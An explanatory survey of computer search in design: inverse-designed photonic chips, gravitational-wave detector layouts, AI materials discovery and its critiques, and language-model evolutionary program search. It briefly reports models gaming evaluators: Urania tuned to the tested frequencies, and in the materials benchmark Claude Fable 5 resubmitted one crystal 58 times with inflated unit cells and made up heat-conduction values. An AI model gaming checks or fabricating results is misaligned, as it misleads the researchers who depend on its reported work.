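Optical chips guide light through channels about a micrometre wide. In 2026 a team from Harvard and the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light published three inverse-designed components in silicon nitride, a material that loses very little light. Harvard SEAS's *Algorithm-designed photonic circuits beyond human intuition* describes them as 500 times smaller than conventional designs. The method was a gradient search closely related to topology optimization, although Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'* credits an AI algorithm.

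*Inverse-Designed Silicon Nitride Nanophotonics*, a preprint by Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), reports measurements of a component that splits two frequencies of infrared light into separate channels. In the smallest version, 5 by 5 micrometres, the simulated leakage between channels was about 16%. In the finished device it was about 20% in one channel and 50% in the other, which the team blames on imperfectly angled side walls and incompletely filled gaps. An 8-by-8-micrometre splitter for a different pair of frequencies leaked about 8%, compared with 5% in simulation.

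Another component sorts light by the shape of its beam. Leakage varied by 15 decibels across the band in the 8-by-8 version, but by only 1 decibel in a 15-by-10 version. The third component is a mirror. The target was a reflectivity above 92% at four wavelengths, and the best measured value was 98.5%. The team also removed small features from all the designs by hand, because such features were likely to come out wrong in manufacture.

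These benchmarks compare the team's own devices at different sizes, so they don't show whether a conventional splitter 500 times larger would leak less. Very small inverse-designed parts already existed in silicon. Bi and colleagues cite a beam splitter from 2015 that measures 2.4 by 2.4 micrometres. Silicon parts can be smaller than silicon nitride ones because silicon contrasts more strongly with the surrounding glass. The team's advance was to make such parts in thick silicon nitride. Only hand-engineered components had been available in that material, team member Pascal Del'Haye says in Optics & Photonics News' *Unlocking More Compact Photonic Components*. *Inverse Design of Integrated Photonic Components for Visible-Light Applications* (2026) extends the approach to visible light and tests some of its components against conventional ones.

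### One setup that contains many experiments

The physicist Mario Krenn, now at the University of Tübingen, uses search to design whole experiments. He began when his team was stuck on a quantum optics experiment and he left a program searching overnight. By the next day, it had found an arrangement that worked but seemed counterintuitive (Leong, 2026, *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined*).

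The most ambitious project so far aimed to improve detectors of gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space caused by events such as colliding black holes. The LIGO observatory, which first detected these waves in 2015, sends laser light along two arms, each four kilometres long, and compares the returning beams. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, published in a journal in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari looked for a better arrangement of lasers and mirrors.

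Just ten optical elements can be arranged in more than 100 million ways, and gradient-based search cannot move between these arrangements if each mirror is either present or absent. The team therefore invented a large adjustable setup, the *quasi-universal interferometer*. It is a grid of cells, most of which hold a beamsplitter (a partly transparent mirror that divides a beam) surrounded by four mirrors. Some cells hold a device that sends light along different paths depending on its direction. Light can enter on three sides of the grid, and a detector sits on the fourth.

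A mirror that lets nearly all the light through has almost no effect, so the program can remove a mirror gradually by making it more transparent. A partly transparent mirror is therefore an intermediate state between having a mirror and not having one, like the grey densities in topology optimization. A 3-by-3 grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers, and a 5-by-5 grid has 463. One set of values reproduces Voyager, the proposed next generation of LIGO, and others give layouts nobody has tried.

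The search program, Urania, works like this:

1. Fill a pool with thousands of grids, either with random settings or with solutions to related problems.
2. Pick a grid, with the odds in favour of good ones, and change its settings slightly at random.
3. Follow the gradient until the design stops improving. If it is now better than the grid from the pool, put it in that grid's place. About 1,000 of these climbs run at once.
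4. Meanwhile, pick other designs, remove parts that make no difference, and add the simpler versions to the pool.

The whole search took about 1.5 million processor-hours. Scores hardly changed for long periods, then jumped when Urania found a new strategy, even though each optimization run follows a gradient.

Urania also exploited its evaluator. Krenn and colleagues score each design at 100 frequencies because, when they used fewer, the program placed narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly the tested frequencies.

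### Better than Voyager, on paper

For a fair comparison, the team also tuned more than 50 parameters of Voyager for each scientific target. The table shows how many designs beat the tuned Voyager and the largest factor by which the best design improved sensitivity.

| Target | Frequencies (hertz) | Designs | Gain over tuned Voyager | Gain over original Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 | 7 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
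| Early black holes | 10–30 | 10 | 2.2 | 9.5 |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 3 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Aftermath of neutron star mergers | 800–3,000 | 39 | 5.3 | 9.0 |

The designs add up to 59, though Krenn and colleagues usually give the number as 50. In the search for early black holes, tuning the old layout probably accounts for most of the 9.5.

The average gains are smaller than these maximums, at a factor of 1.6 for supernovae and 4.1 for neutron star mergers. A detector that is twice as sensitive can detect events twice as far away in every direction, so the number of events it can observe grows with the cube of its sensitivity. Krenn and colleagues calculate that the supernova design could detect 3.8 times as many events and the merger design 68.7 times as many. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, from a group that took part in the work, gives a figure of about 50 for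 the merger design.

Nobody has built any of these detectors. The main comparison covers quantum noise and laser noise. The team also calculated thermal noise for simplified versions of the designs and found it unacceptably high in those with short cavities, the spaces where light bounces between mirrors. They raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimized again, but the general-purpose design still needs better mirror coatings to reach its full advantage. Caltech Experimental Gravity lists noise from mirror suspensions and alignment control among the effects still to include, and warns that these may change which layouts are best. It suggests a tabletop prototype as a first test. Krenn and colleagues think most of the designs could fit the existing LIGO sites without new kilometre-long vacuum tubes.

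Much of the computing time was spent running the simulator repeatedly to estimate gradients. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to imitate the simulator. They started with a million random designs, fewer than 5% of which were usable. They then used the network to search for designs, checked the results in the real simulator, added them to the training data, and repeated the process.

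On a 3-by-3 grid, this method took about 3.4 hours to reach a set sensitivity, while direct search took 32 hours. On a single cell it saved only about 16 minutes. Even the first network led to designs far better than any it had learned from. The team kept the grids small and did not try to beat LIGO with them. Krenn (2025) describes another solution, a new simulator that calculates gradients itself.

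### What people learned from the designs

In LIGO, one laser enters at the corner where the arms meet, and a beamsplitter divides its light between the arms. Most of the designs that Krenn and colleagues examined send a separate laser into each arm and bring the beams together at the corner. If the two lasers are exactly out of step, their light cancels at one exit while the signals from the two arms add up. The general-purpose design has one fewer quantity to control than Voyager and needs two 36-watt lasers instead of Voyager's single 152-watt laser. Keeping the timing between two lasers this exact may be difficult, but splitting one laser near the corner would avoid the problem.

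An engineer could apply this principle without running Urania again. But the principle was partly a rediscovery, because the physicist Ronald Drever had proposed a similar configuration decades earlier.

The supernova design more plausibly contains a new idea. Some of its light circulates through a 17-metre cavity between mirrors that weigh only 10 grams, so changes in the pressure of the light move them. Their movement changes the light, which amplifies the signal about a thousandfold and the quantum noise only a little. When the team made the mirrors infinitely heavy in the simulation, so that the light could not move them, the amplification disappeared. Physicists already knew of this effect, called an *optical spring*, in LIGO's standard layout. Krenn and colleagues describe the new version as a generalization of it.

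Making a design easier to explain can reduce its performance. The team accepted half the sensitivity in the neutron star design to get a simpler setup. The number of detectable events scales with the cube of sensitivity, so the simpler setup would detect an eighth as many.

People did not extract a principle from the Princeton chips. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta says in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. The chips are probably hard to understand because a pixel of metal has no function of its own, whereas physicists know what each mirror and laser does. Many different patterns also give nearly the same response, so much of the detail in any one pattern may be accidental. The group can reuse its search program for the next chip, but the finished pattern is little help to someone drawing one by hand.

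### Applying the four tests

The detectors pass the tuning test more convincingly than the antennas or circuits did, because Krenn and colleagues tuned the old layout extensively and it still didn't match them. This is strong evidence but not proof, since the tuning could have stopped at a local optimum. The radio and optical chips also pass, because no setting of a template's few dimensions would produce their irregular patterns.

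The designs in all three fields have new structures but mostly rely on familiar physical principles. The amplifier's metal still guides and reflects radio waves, and the detectors compare beams of light. The supernova detector comes closest to meeting Arthur's standard for a radically novel technology, although it too builds on a known effect.

A jump above trend is harder to establish. The detectors exist only as designs, so they have not broken a record, and the 500-fold reduction in size has no earlier trend to compare it with. Adoption of the detector designs must wait until someone builds one. Inverse design itself has spread more widely in optics, where Bi and colleagues cite working devices in silicon, diamond, silicon carbide and lithium niobate.

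## Materials discovery

Since 2023, search programs have proposed millions of inorganic crystals, the class of solids that includes battery electrodes, semiconductors and many magnets. It is often unclear whether anyone can make a proposed crystal, whereas engineers can usually build a radio chip that a search program designs, even if it performs a little worse than in simulation. Chemists who closely examined samples of the proposed crystals found that many were slight variations on known compounds.

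### From a proposed crystal to a useful material

A crystal is a small arrangement of atoms, called the unit cell, that repeats in every direction. A program can describe it by the shape of the cell, the elements in it, and the position of each atom. Many compounds share the same arrangement and differ only in their elements, and chemists call such a shared arrangement a *prototype*. The search for a new material goes through five stages:

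1. Propose a crystal.
2. Estimate its energy with *density functional theory* (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation. DFT is slow, so most programs first use a neural network to discard poor candidates.
3. Compare that energy with the energies of known compounds that contain the same elements.
4. Try to make the crystal, usually by mixing and heating powders, and check the product with X-rays.
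5. Measure whether it does anything useful.

The third stage compares a candidate's energy with that of known compounds. Suppose the elements A and B form two known compounds, A₃B with an energy of −1.0 electronvolts per atom and AB₃ with −1.2. An equal mixture of the two contains as much A as B and averages −1.1. A proposed compound AB with an energy of −1.0 would therefore tend to break down into the mixture, while one with −1.15 would be stable. On a graph of energy against composition, the stable compounds are the corners of a lower boundary called the *convex hull*. A candidate's distance above the hull measures how unstable it is. Each new stable compound lowers the hull and may leave an older compound above it.

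Chemists may not be able to make a crystal that lies on the hull, and some crystals above it are easy to find. Diamond, for example, lies above the hull because it is slightly less stable than graphite.

The programs propose crystals in two main ways. The first, *substitution* (also called ion exchange), keeps a known structure and swaps its elements. It might turn calcium titanate, CaTiO₃, into SrTiO₃ or SrZrS₃, guided by how often each swap occurs among known compounds. Its design space contains only known structures, so it can never produce a new structure.

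The other way is to generate the whole crystal from noise. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's MatterGen, a diffusion model trained on about 608,000 crystals. During training, a program gradually scrambled each crystal by shifting its atoms, distorting its cell and hiding its elements, and a neural network learned to reverse these changes. To propose a crystal, the network starts from a random arrangement and refines it step by step. It can produce structures that match no known prototype.

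### GNoME's 381,000 stable crystals

Google DeepMind's GNoME relied largely on substitution. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) describe training a neural network on about 69,000 materials to predict a crystal's energy. They generated more than a billion candidates by swapping elements, sometimes at only some of an element's positions. They used the network to select promising candidates, checked those with DFT, and retrained the network on the results. A second branch started from chemical formulas and tried 100 random arrangements of atoms for each promising one. Over six rounds, the success rate of the network's picks rose from under 6% to over 80% in the first branch, and from under 3% to 33% in the second.

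GNoME found 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. Of these, 381,000 remained stable when also compared with one another, adding to the 48,000 stable crystals known before. Merchant and colleagues count 45,500 new prototypes among GNoME's crystals and report that 736 of its structures match crystals that experimenters had made independently.

Two chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, were less impressed. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, argue that a proposed material should meet three criteria:

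- Novelty: it is more than a trivial extension of known compounds.
- Credibility: a laboratory could actually make it.
- Utility: there is some evidence that it does something useful.

Cheetham and Seshadri read the first 250 entries in an online selection of GNoME's crystals, then picked ten at random from the full list of 384,870. All ten had a known structure. The full list included 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are radioactive and available only in tiny amounts, and another 23,529 that contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up about 11% of the list. One entry in the online selection, TbSmF₃₀, would have molecules of fluorine gas trapped inside a solid. Cheetham and Seshadri wrote that they had "yet to find any strikingly novel compounds", though they expected some existed and thought the underlying method was sound. They preferred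 to call the crystals proposed compounds, not materials, because nobody had demonstrated a use for any of them.

DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all its claims (*Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*). The company pointed out that scientists had independently made hundreds of the crystals, and said that putting different elements into known structures was part of the design.

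The independent syntheses are good evidence of credibility. They are weaker evidence of novelty, and the point about known structures is largely a concession that many of the crystals are refinements. However, a sample of ten is too small to refute the claim of 45,500 new prototypes. If each prototype occurs in at least one of the stable crystals, at least 12% of those crystals have a new prototype, and ten random picks could miss all of them up to 28% of the time.

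The critics' better evidence comes from the list as a whole. Its four most common symmetry groups, which cover about 34% of the entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Among the 24 most common groups in the main database of experimental crystals, only one lacks such a centre, and it covers about 1% of the entries. A difference this large suggests a systematic error, and Cheetham and Seshadri think they have identified it.

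### Atoms that share a site

In a mixed crystal of sodium chloride and potassium chloride, sodium and potassium atoms occupy the same set of sites at random. This arrangement, called *disorder*, is very common. DFT cannot represent a site as 70% sodium and 30% potassium, so the program has to give each atom a definite place. The usual calculations also assume absolute zero and leave out entropy, which favours random arrangements in a hot furnace. The program therefore often predicts an ordered pattern that would not form in practice. Because this pattern has lower symmetry than the disordered crystal, software can misclassify it as a new compound and probably, in some cases, as a new prototype.

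The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory ran into this problem. Its robots mix powders, heat them and take X-ray measurements, while software chooses the recipes and interprets the results. In 2023 the team reported that it had made 41 of 58 new compounds in 17 days, or 43 with some human help. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 and concluded that none was new. The A-Lab team had classed 36 of them as full successes. For 24 of those, the prediction specified an ordered arrangement of atoms, but the measurements gave no evidence of that order, and chemists already knew a disordered version of the compound. The predicted X-ray pattern also fitted the measured one very badly in half of the 36. Five of the products were relatives of the pigment Naples yellow, and chemists had described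 their disordered forms in the 1980s.

In an *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say they used "new" to mean new to the A-Lab's prediction software, not necessarily new to science. They re-analysed the X-ray data by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. Their corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, no longer has "novel" in its title, and it counts a disordered version of the target as a success. The A-Lab is therefore better evidence that robots can make compounds from a computer's list than that those compounds were new. Checking for novelty can also be quick. The software in *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* searched the database of experimental crystals and found close matches for all 43 compounds in a few seconds.

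MatterGen's developers included 117,652 disordered crystals in their novelty check. To test the model in the laboratory, they used it to generate 8,192 candidate crystals for each of four target values of bulk modulus, which measures resistance to compression. Automatic filters reduced these to 75. Experts chose four, and the team managed to make one, TaCr₂O₆, in a disordered form. Its target bulk modulus was 200 gigapascals. Four measurements averaged 158, but the team took the highest, 169, as the best estimate because the powder sample was probably not fully compact. On that basis, they report a result within 20% of the target.

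In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) identifies the product as a disordered tantalum-chromium oxide that chemists first reported in 1971. Its structure, published in 1972, was in the reference data that MatterGen's developers used to check for novelty, and three ordered versions of it were in the training data. The known compound has equal amounts of the two metals, while the one MatterGen predicted has one tantalum atom for every two of chromium. The original fit to the X-ray data had assumed that the atoms do not vibrate, which is impossible. When Juelsholt refitted the published data, tantalum made up about 43% of the metal atoms, closer to the known compound than to the predicted one. The known compound also has a higher bulk modulus, 181 gigapascals.

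Chemists disagree about whether a new ratio in a known mixture counts as a new material. Juelsholt thinks it usually doesn't, because anyone could predict endlessly many such ratios. By the tuning test, MatterGen's material is clearly local refinement, since a chemist could reach it by adjusting the ratio of tantalum to chromium. But this one case doesn't show that MatterGen generally repeats its training data. Juelsholt could not match its other published crystals to known compounds, apart from some iron-based oxides that the developers themselves had flagged.

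### Stability against novelty

Szymanski and Bartel (2025), who had both worked on the A-Lab, compared the old and new methods in *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals*. They collected 500 crystals from each of six methods, excluding any already in the Materials Project, a large public database, and ran DFT on all of them. They counted a crystal as stable only if it lay on the hull, and they checked whether its structure matched any prototype in a standard library.

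| Method | How it proposes crystals | Stable | New prototype | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ion exchange | swaps similar elements in known compounds | 9.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Random enumeration | puts random elements into known prototypes | 1.4% | 0% | 0% |
| MatterGen | diffusion from noise | 3.0% | 7.2% | 0% |
| CrystaLLM | language model that writes crystal files | 2.4% | 1.0% | 0% |
| FTCP | neural network that samples near known compounds | 2.0% | 1.8% | 0% |
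| CDVAE | diffusion from noise, guided by a learned code | 1.8% | 8.2% | 0% |

Ion exchange produced three times as many stable compounds as the best generative model, but it cannot produce new structures. The two diffusion models produced the most new structures. This is about as direct a comparison of refinement and novelty as any field offers, because every method was scored by the same evaluator and checked for new structures against the same library.

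The zeros in the last column are less conclusive than they look. The four generative models returned about 91 crystals with new prototypes. If these were as likely to be stable as each model's other crystals, we would expect only about two to be stable, with a 12% chance of none. But most of the 91 lay more than 0.1 electronvolts per atom above the hull, so few of them were close to being stable.

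FTCP shows the same trade-off within a single method. Its users can choose how far from known compounds it samples. When it sampled close to them, 38% of its crystals were new to the database, and 2% of the new ones were stable. When it sampled farther away, up to 95% were new, and at most 1% of those were stable.

MatterGen's developers had published a much higher success rate, about 38%, mainly because they counted anything within 0.1 electronvolts of the hull as stable. Under that looser rule, ion exchange reached 58% in Szymanski and Bartel's test, and the generative models reached 11 to 20%. More training data also helped, raising MatterGen's rate under the stricter rule from 3.0% to 5.4%. Zeni and colleagues found that, for compounds of five elements, MatterGen produced more stable structures from about 10,000 samples than substitution did from 70,000. Substitution did as well or better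 for compounds of three or four elements.

Szymanski and Bartel then used a neural network to discard crystals it predicted to be unstable. The share of stable crystals rose to 15.2% for ion exchange and 22.4% for FTCP, but stayed below 9% for both diffusion models. The network's average error was 0.047 electronvolts per atom on crystals from ion exchange and about 0.155 on those from the diffusion models, probably because the diffusion models' crystals were less like its training data. A learned evaluator is therefore least reliable for the most original candidates, which makes it harder for a search to keep a new kind of design when it finds one.

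Generative models did better when the target was a specific property. FTCP produced materials with a band gap (an electronic property that matters for semiconductors) near 3 electronvolts 61.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for ion exchange. When the target was an extreme value, a bulk modulus of at least 300 gigapascals, FTCP's success rate was 9.2%, barely above ion exchange's 8.6%. The database contains few materials that stiff, so the model had few examples to learn from.

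### Synthesis as a bottleneck

A computer can check a mathematical proof easily and exactly, but checking a predicted crystal eventually requires making it in a furnace with a recipe that works. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, obtained 36 of its 57 targets, but only 30% of the 353 recipes it tried produced the intended compound. Of the 17 failures, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. In others, an ingredient evaporated or the sample turned to glass, and three targets were probably unstable because the calculations had misjudged their energies. Within the narrow range of energies the team tested, a crystal's calculated stability did not clearly predict whether the robots could make it.

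Language models can now propose crystals too, but they are much worse at working out how to make them. In 2026 the startup Discovered Materials published its own test, *Material Discovery Bench*, in which seven models searched for an electrical insulator that conducts heat well. Such a material would help cool chips that stack memory and logic. Each material had to meet targets for heat conduction, electrical behaviour and stiffness, and the models also had to supply a recipe for making it. They produced more than 500 materials that passed the computational tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with an average of four per run. Only one of these materials came with a plausible recipe, also from GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company was still trying to make it when it published the results.

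A language model graded the recipes using criteria written by human specialists, who also checked its grading. The figure of 500 is probably generous. The published criteria require a crystal to be dynamically stable, meaning that its atoms return to their positions after a slight displacement. Such a crystal is at a local energy minimum but could still lie far above the hull.

The models also exploited the evaluator. In one run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times, describing it with larger and larger unit cells, which the novelty checker accepted as different crystals. In another, it made up heat conduction values in 15 submissions in a row.

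### The position in late 2026

Newer generators are better at avoiding unstable crystals. Winn's *AI helps design new materials that work in the real world* (2026) describes CrysVCD, an add-on from MIT that applies basic rules of chemical bonding before the compute-intensive part of generation begins. Nearly 70% of the resulting crystals passed a strict test of dynamic stability. This figure isn't comparable with Szymanski and Bartel's percentages, which are based on distance from the hull. Winn adds that the millions of designs now available have not led to a large increase in the number of new materials in products.

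At a scientific forum in 2026, Konstantin Novoselov, who shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics, similarly said that the field had been very active for five or six years but that he had not seen any major breakthrough. The journalist Zhan Yuan (2026) reports this in *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗* ("Will AI that 'finds' new materials replace scientists?"), and also quotes a more optimistic materials scientist at Northwestern University, who says that an alloy that once took 20 years to develop might now take six months to three years. More than 100,000 metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous crystals, already exist, and Jürgen Caro, a chemist in Hanover, thinks the important task now is to make them survive moisture and impurities rather than to find more candidates. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, likewise name scarce data and the complexity of synthesis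 as the main obstacles, and recommend combining AI with chemical insight.

### New compounds and new structures

Compounds made by substitution fail the tuning test, because the elements on each site are parameters a chemist would naturally vary. Structures from diffusion models that match no known prototype pass it, so in theory they are new kinds of design. But none of those in Szymanski and Bartel's comparison was stable, and nobody has shown that such structures perform any function, let alone by a new principle.

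Whether there is a jump above trend depends on the metric. DeepMind described GNoME's crystals as equivalent to nearly 800 years of knowledge. Taken literally, this would be a large discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale, but the jump is in the number of predictions. MatterGen's one synthesized crystal had a lower bulk modulus than a compound from the 1970s.

Researchers use the databases and the learned energy models to screen for battery materials and superconductors. Zhan reports that in July 2026 an AI agent called ElementsClaw screened 2.4 million crystals and predicted 68,000 possible superconductors. No product has been reported to use a crystal that GNoME or MatterGen introduced. It is early to expect one, since a new material typically takes 10 to 20 years to get from the laboratory to an application, and GNoME's list dates from 2023.

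## Language models that rewrite programs

Computer programs suit automated search better than crystals do, because a computer can test a program in seconds, and Koza's group was evolving programs decades ago. The hard part was varying them. A random change to ordinary code usually breaks it, since one missing bracket can stop a program from running. Koza avoided this by swapping only branches of the same type, but someone had to choose suitable commands for each kind of problem, and his method swapped branches without regard to what they did.

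A large language model can supply the variation step instead. It has learned from a great deal of code that people wrote, so its rewrites usually run, and a single rewrite can replace a program's whole approach. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, collected the full records of 121 searches of this kind. They went back to 36 moments when a search had set a new best score and gave a model the same prompt ten more times. In the median case all ten rewrites ran and passed the evaluator's checks, none was a copy of the original program, and they reached 76% of its score. (These prompts had already worked once, so an average prompt may do worse.)

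In the ten-bit problem, a person had to guess that an inverting bit would help. A language model supplies many such guesses, based on how people have solved similar problems.

### FunSearch

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that helped to establish the method. One of its tasks was online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin at once, using as few bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, chooses the bin with the least room in which the item still fits. FunSearch tries to improve the rule as follows:

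1. The user writes a program that packs the items and an evaluator that counts the bins. Only one short function, which gives each bin a priority, is open to change. It starts as best fit.
2. FunSearch copies this function into several separate populations, called islands.
3. It picks an island at random and draws two functions from it, with the odds in favour of high scores and short code.
4. It puts both in a prompt, the worse one first, labelled as versions 0 and 1. The prompt ends with the first line of version 2, and the model writes the rest.
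5. It runs the new function. If the function crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid packing, FunSearch discards it. Otherwise it stores the function and its score on the same island.
6. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each one with the best function from a surviving island.

A typical experiment used about a million samples from the model. For bin packing, FunSearch found a rule that uses the tightest bin only if the item almost fills it, and otherwise tends to choose a bin with more room. This avoids leaving gaps too small to use. In simulated problems with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more. The gain was smaller on a standard set of test problems, where the largest improvement cut the excess from 4.94% to 2.47%. Best fit has no numbers to tune, so FunSearch's rule is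 a different kind of rule, though a simple one.

FunSearch also set a mathematical record for cap sets. These are sets of points with no three in a line, chosen from an *n*-dimensional grid with three positions along each axis (lines that leave one side come back on the other). The size of the largest cap set grows roughly as *C*^*n*, and mathematicians knew that *C* was at least 2.2180 and at most 2.756. FunSearch's first successful program raised the lower bound to 2.2184. The researchers then read the code, noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates alike, and restricted the search to sets with that symmetry. This raised the bound to 2.2202, so about four fifths of the improvement came after people had understood the first result.

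### AlphaEvolve

FunSearch could change only 10 to 20 lines of a single function. Its successor, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe, can change hundreds of lines across a whole file. The loop is similar:

1. The user marks the parts of a program that may change and supplies an evaluator, which can return several scores.
2. AlphaEvolve draws a parent from its archive, along with other programs to serve as inspiration. The archive combines islands with a grid like that of MAP-Elites.
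3. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, and any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers.
4. A language model replies with edits, each giving a passage to find and the text to put in its place. For short programs it can rewrite everything. A fast model makes most of the proposals and a stronger one makes some of them.
5. The evaluator tests the new program on easy cases first and goes on to harder ones only if the results are promising.
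6. AlphaEvolve adds the program and its scores to the archive.

AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. It also works better with stronger models, which FunSearch did not.

One of AlphaEvolve's problems was to fit 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The record was 2.6340, and AlphaEvolve reached 2.6358, an improvement of 0.07%. A packing is described by 78 numbers, two coordinates and a radius for each circle, so the improvement counts as refinement under the tuning test. But for many of its mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for the answer. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, and starts from the best answer so far. Early programs tend to make large improvements to crude answers, while later ones tend to make fine adjustments, so the search method can change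 several times in a run that produces a single set of numbers.

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues later tested it on 67 problems (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025), and it again rediscovered the best known solution in most cases.

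### New strategies or better settings

A program's score can rise because it has a new strategy or because it has better numbers. To tell these apart, Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model sort the edits in their records into nine types. The most common type was changing a number, such as a threshold. About a tenth of the edits changed a program's architecture, and their odds of raising the score were 1.55 times those of other edits. Edits that added an outside software library had the highest odds, at 3.58 times those of other edits, but this was the only type on which the model and a human checker agreed poorly.

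The team then took programs from the middle of mathematical runs, kept their structure fixed, and let an ordinary optimizer try 24 settings of their numerical values. Of the 15 programs they compared with the final result of the same run, 13 matched or beat it. One run had ended at 0.521, but the optimizer reached 0.886 from a program that run had already found. Much of the later work in these runs was therefore tuning that a simpler tool could have done.

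But the optimizer could not have supplied the structure, which came from a small number of rewrites. On the mathematical tasks, the median winning program was six rewrites from the starting one, and most of the budget went to dead-end branches. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of ones they had deleted earlier in the same lineage. The runs were short, at 100 rounds each, and stronger models may waste less.

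A new structure can also perform worse than an old one because nobody has tuned it. The new layout for the suspension bridge girder saved less weight than the tuned conventional layout until engineers adjusted its plates. *MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) describes a system that evolves programs for analysing cosmological data. The system tunes the numbers in each new program before scoring it, so that a good idea with bad initial settings has a chance to be kept.

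Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SEAEVO*, try to make the search change strategy more often. Their additions work with existing systems such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, two open-source relatives of AlphaEvolve. Before writing code, the model has to describe its strategy in plain English. The system groups programs by these descriptions and shows the model examples from more than one group. Every ten rounds, a model reviews the archive and lists which strategies are still improving, which have stalled, and which nobody has tried much. On the circle-packing problem, with three runs of each version, the results were:

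| Additions | Average | Best | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5023 | 2.5099 | $0.54 |
| Written strategies | 2.5043 | 2.6310 | $0.61 |
| Examples from different groups | 2.5224 | 2.6310 | $0.51 |
| Regular review | 2.5634 | 2.6356 | $0.56 |
| All three | 2.6297 | 2.6353 | $0.71 |

Each addition on its own raised the best score a lot but the average much less. This suggests that a run either found a better approach or stayed near 2.5, and that the full system found the better approach more reliably. OpenEvolve stayed near 2.47 for all 100 rounds, while the version with the additions passed 2.6 within 30.

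The largest gain was on a computer-systems task called Prism, where the average score rose from 26.3 to 43.6. Almost all of that gain came from one of the three runs, which scored 78.0; the other two must have averaged about 26.4. The additions helped less on tasks with few distinct strategies to find.

Luo and colleagues also tried to measure the diversity of ideas by mapping programs so that those with similar strategies lie close together. On two tasks, ShinkaEvolve's programs clustered in a few regions, and the best programs from the new system lay elsewhere. The maps are weak evidence because one system's strategies came from its written descriptions and the other's from comments in its code, and these two kinds of text might land in different regions even if the strategies were similar.

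A common complaint about these systems is that the programs they produce lack variety. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *TurboEvolve*, note that repeated calls with similar prompts can return near-duplicates, because the model has no access to what it wrote in the other calls. Their system prompts the model for several different programs in one reply, and for more of them when progress stalls.

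In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) applied OpenEvolve to a version of Zarankiewicz's problem. The problem is to find the largest number of cells one can fill in a rectangular grid without filling all nine cells where some three rows cross some three columns. They ran the search on 44 grid sizes for which nobody knew the answer, at a cost of less than $30 each. For three sizes, it reached the known upper limit, which settles the answer (116 for an 11-by-21 grid). For the other 41, it produced the first published lower bounds. Some of these can probably be improved, because the search found the best grid for only four of the seven sizes with known answers that they tested.

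Seven programs reached an optimum. Two write out the finished grid. Two build it from shifted copies of a pattern, and one of these also fills cells greedily. The other three repeatedly empty some cells and refill them. The strategies are clearly different, but the programs come from separate runs, so they don't show whether any one run switched strategies.

### Comparison with repeated sampling

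If the language model supplies the good ideas, the evolutionary part may matter little. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. Their simplest method asks a model for many programs independently and keeps the best. A second method, sequential sampling, also shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran, whatever their scores. Both had a budget of $20 per problem, as did ShinkaEvolve. The table shows five of the nine problems, with earlier records from Novikov and colleagues:

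| Problem | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.6340 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1446 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
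| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

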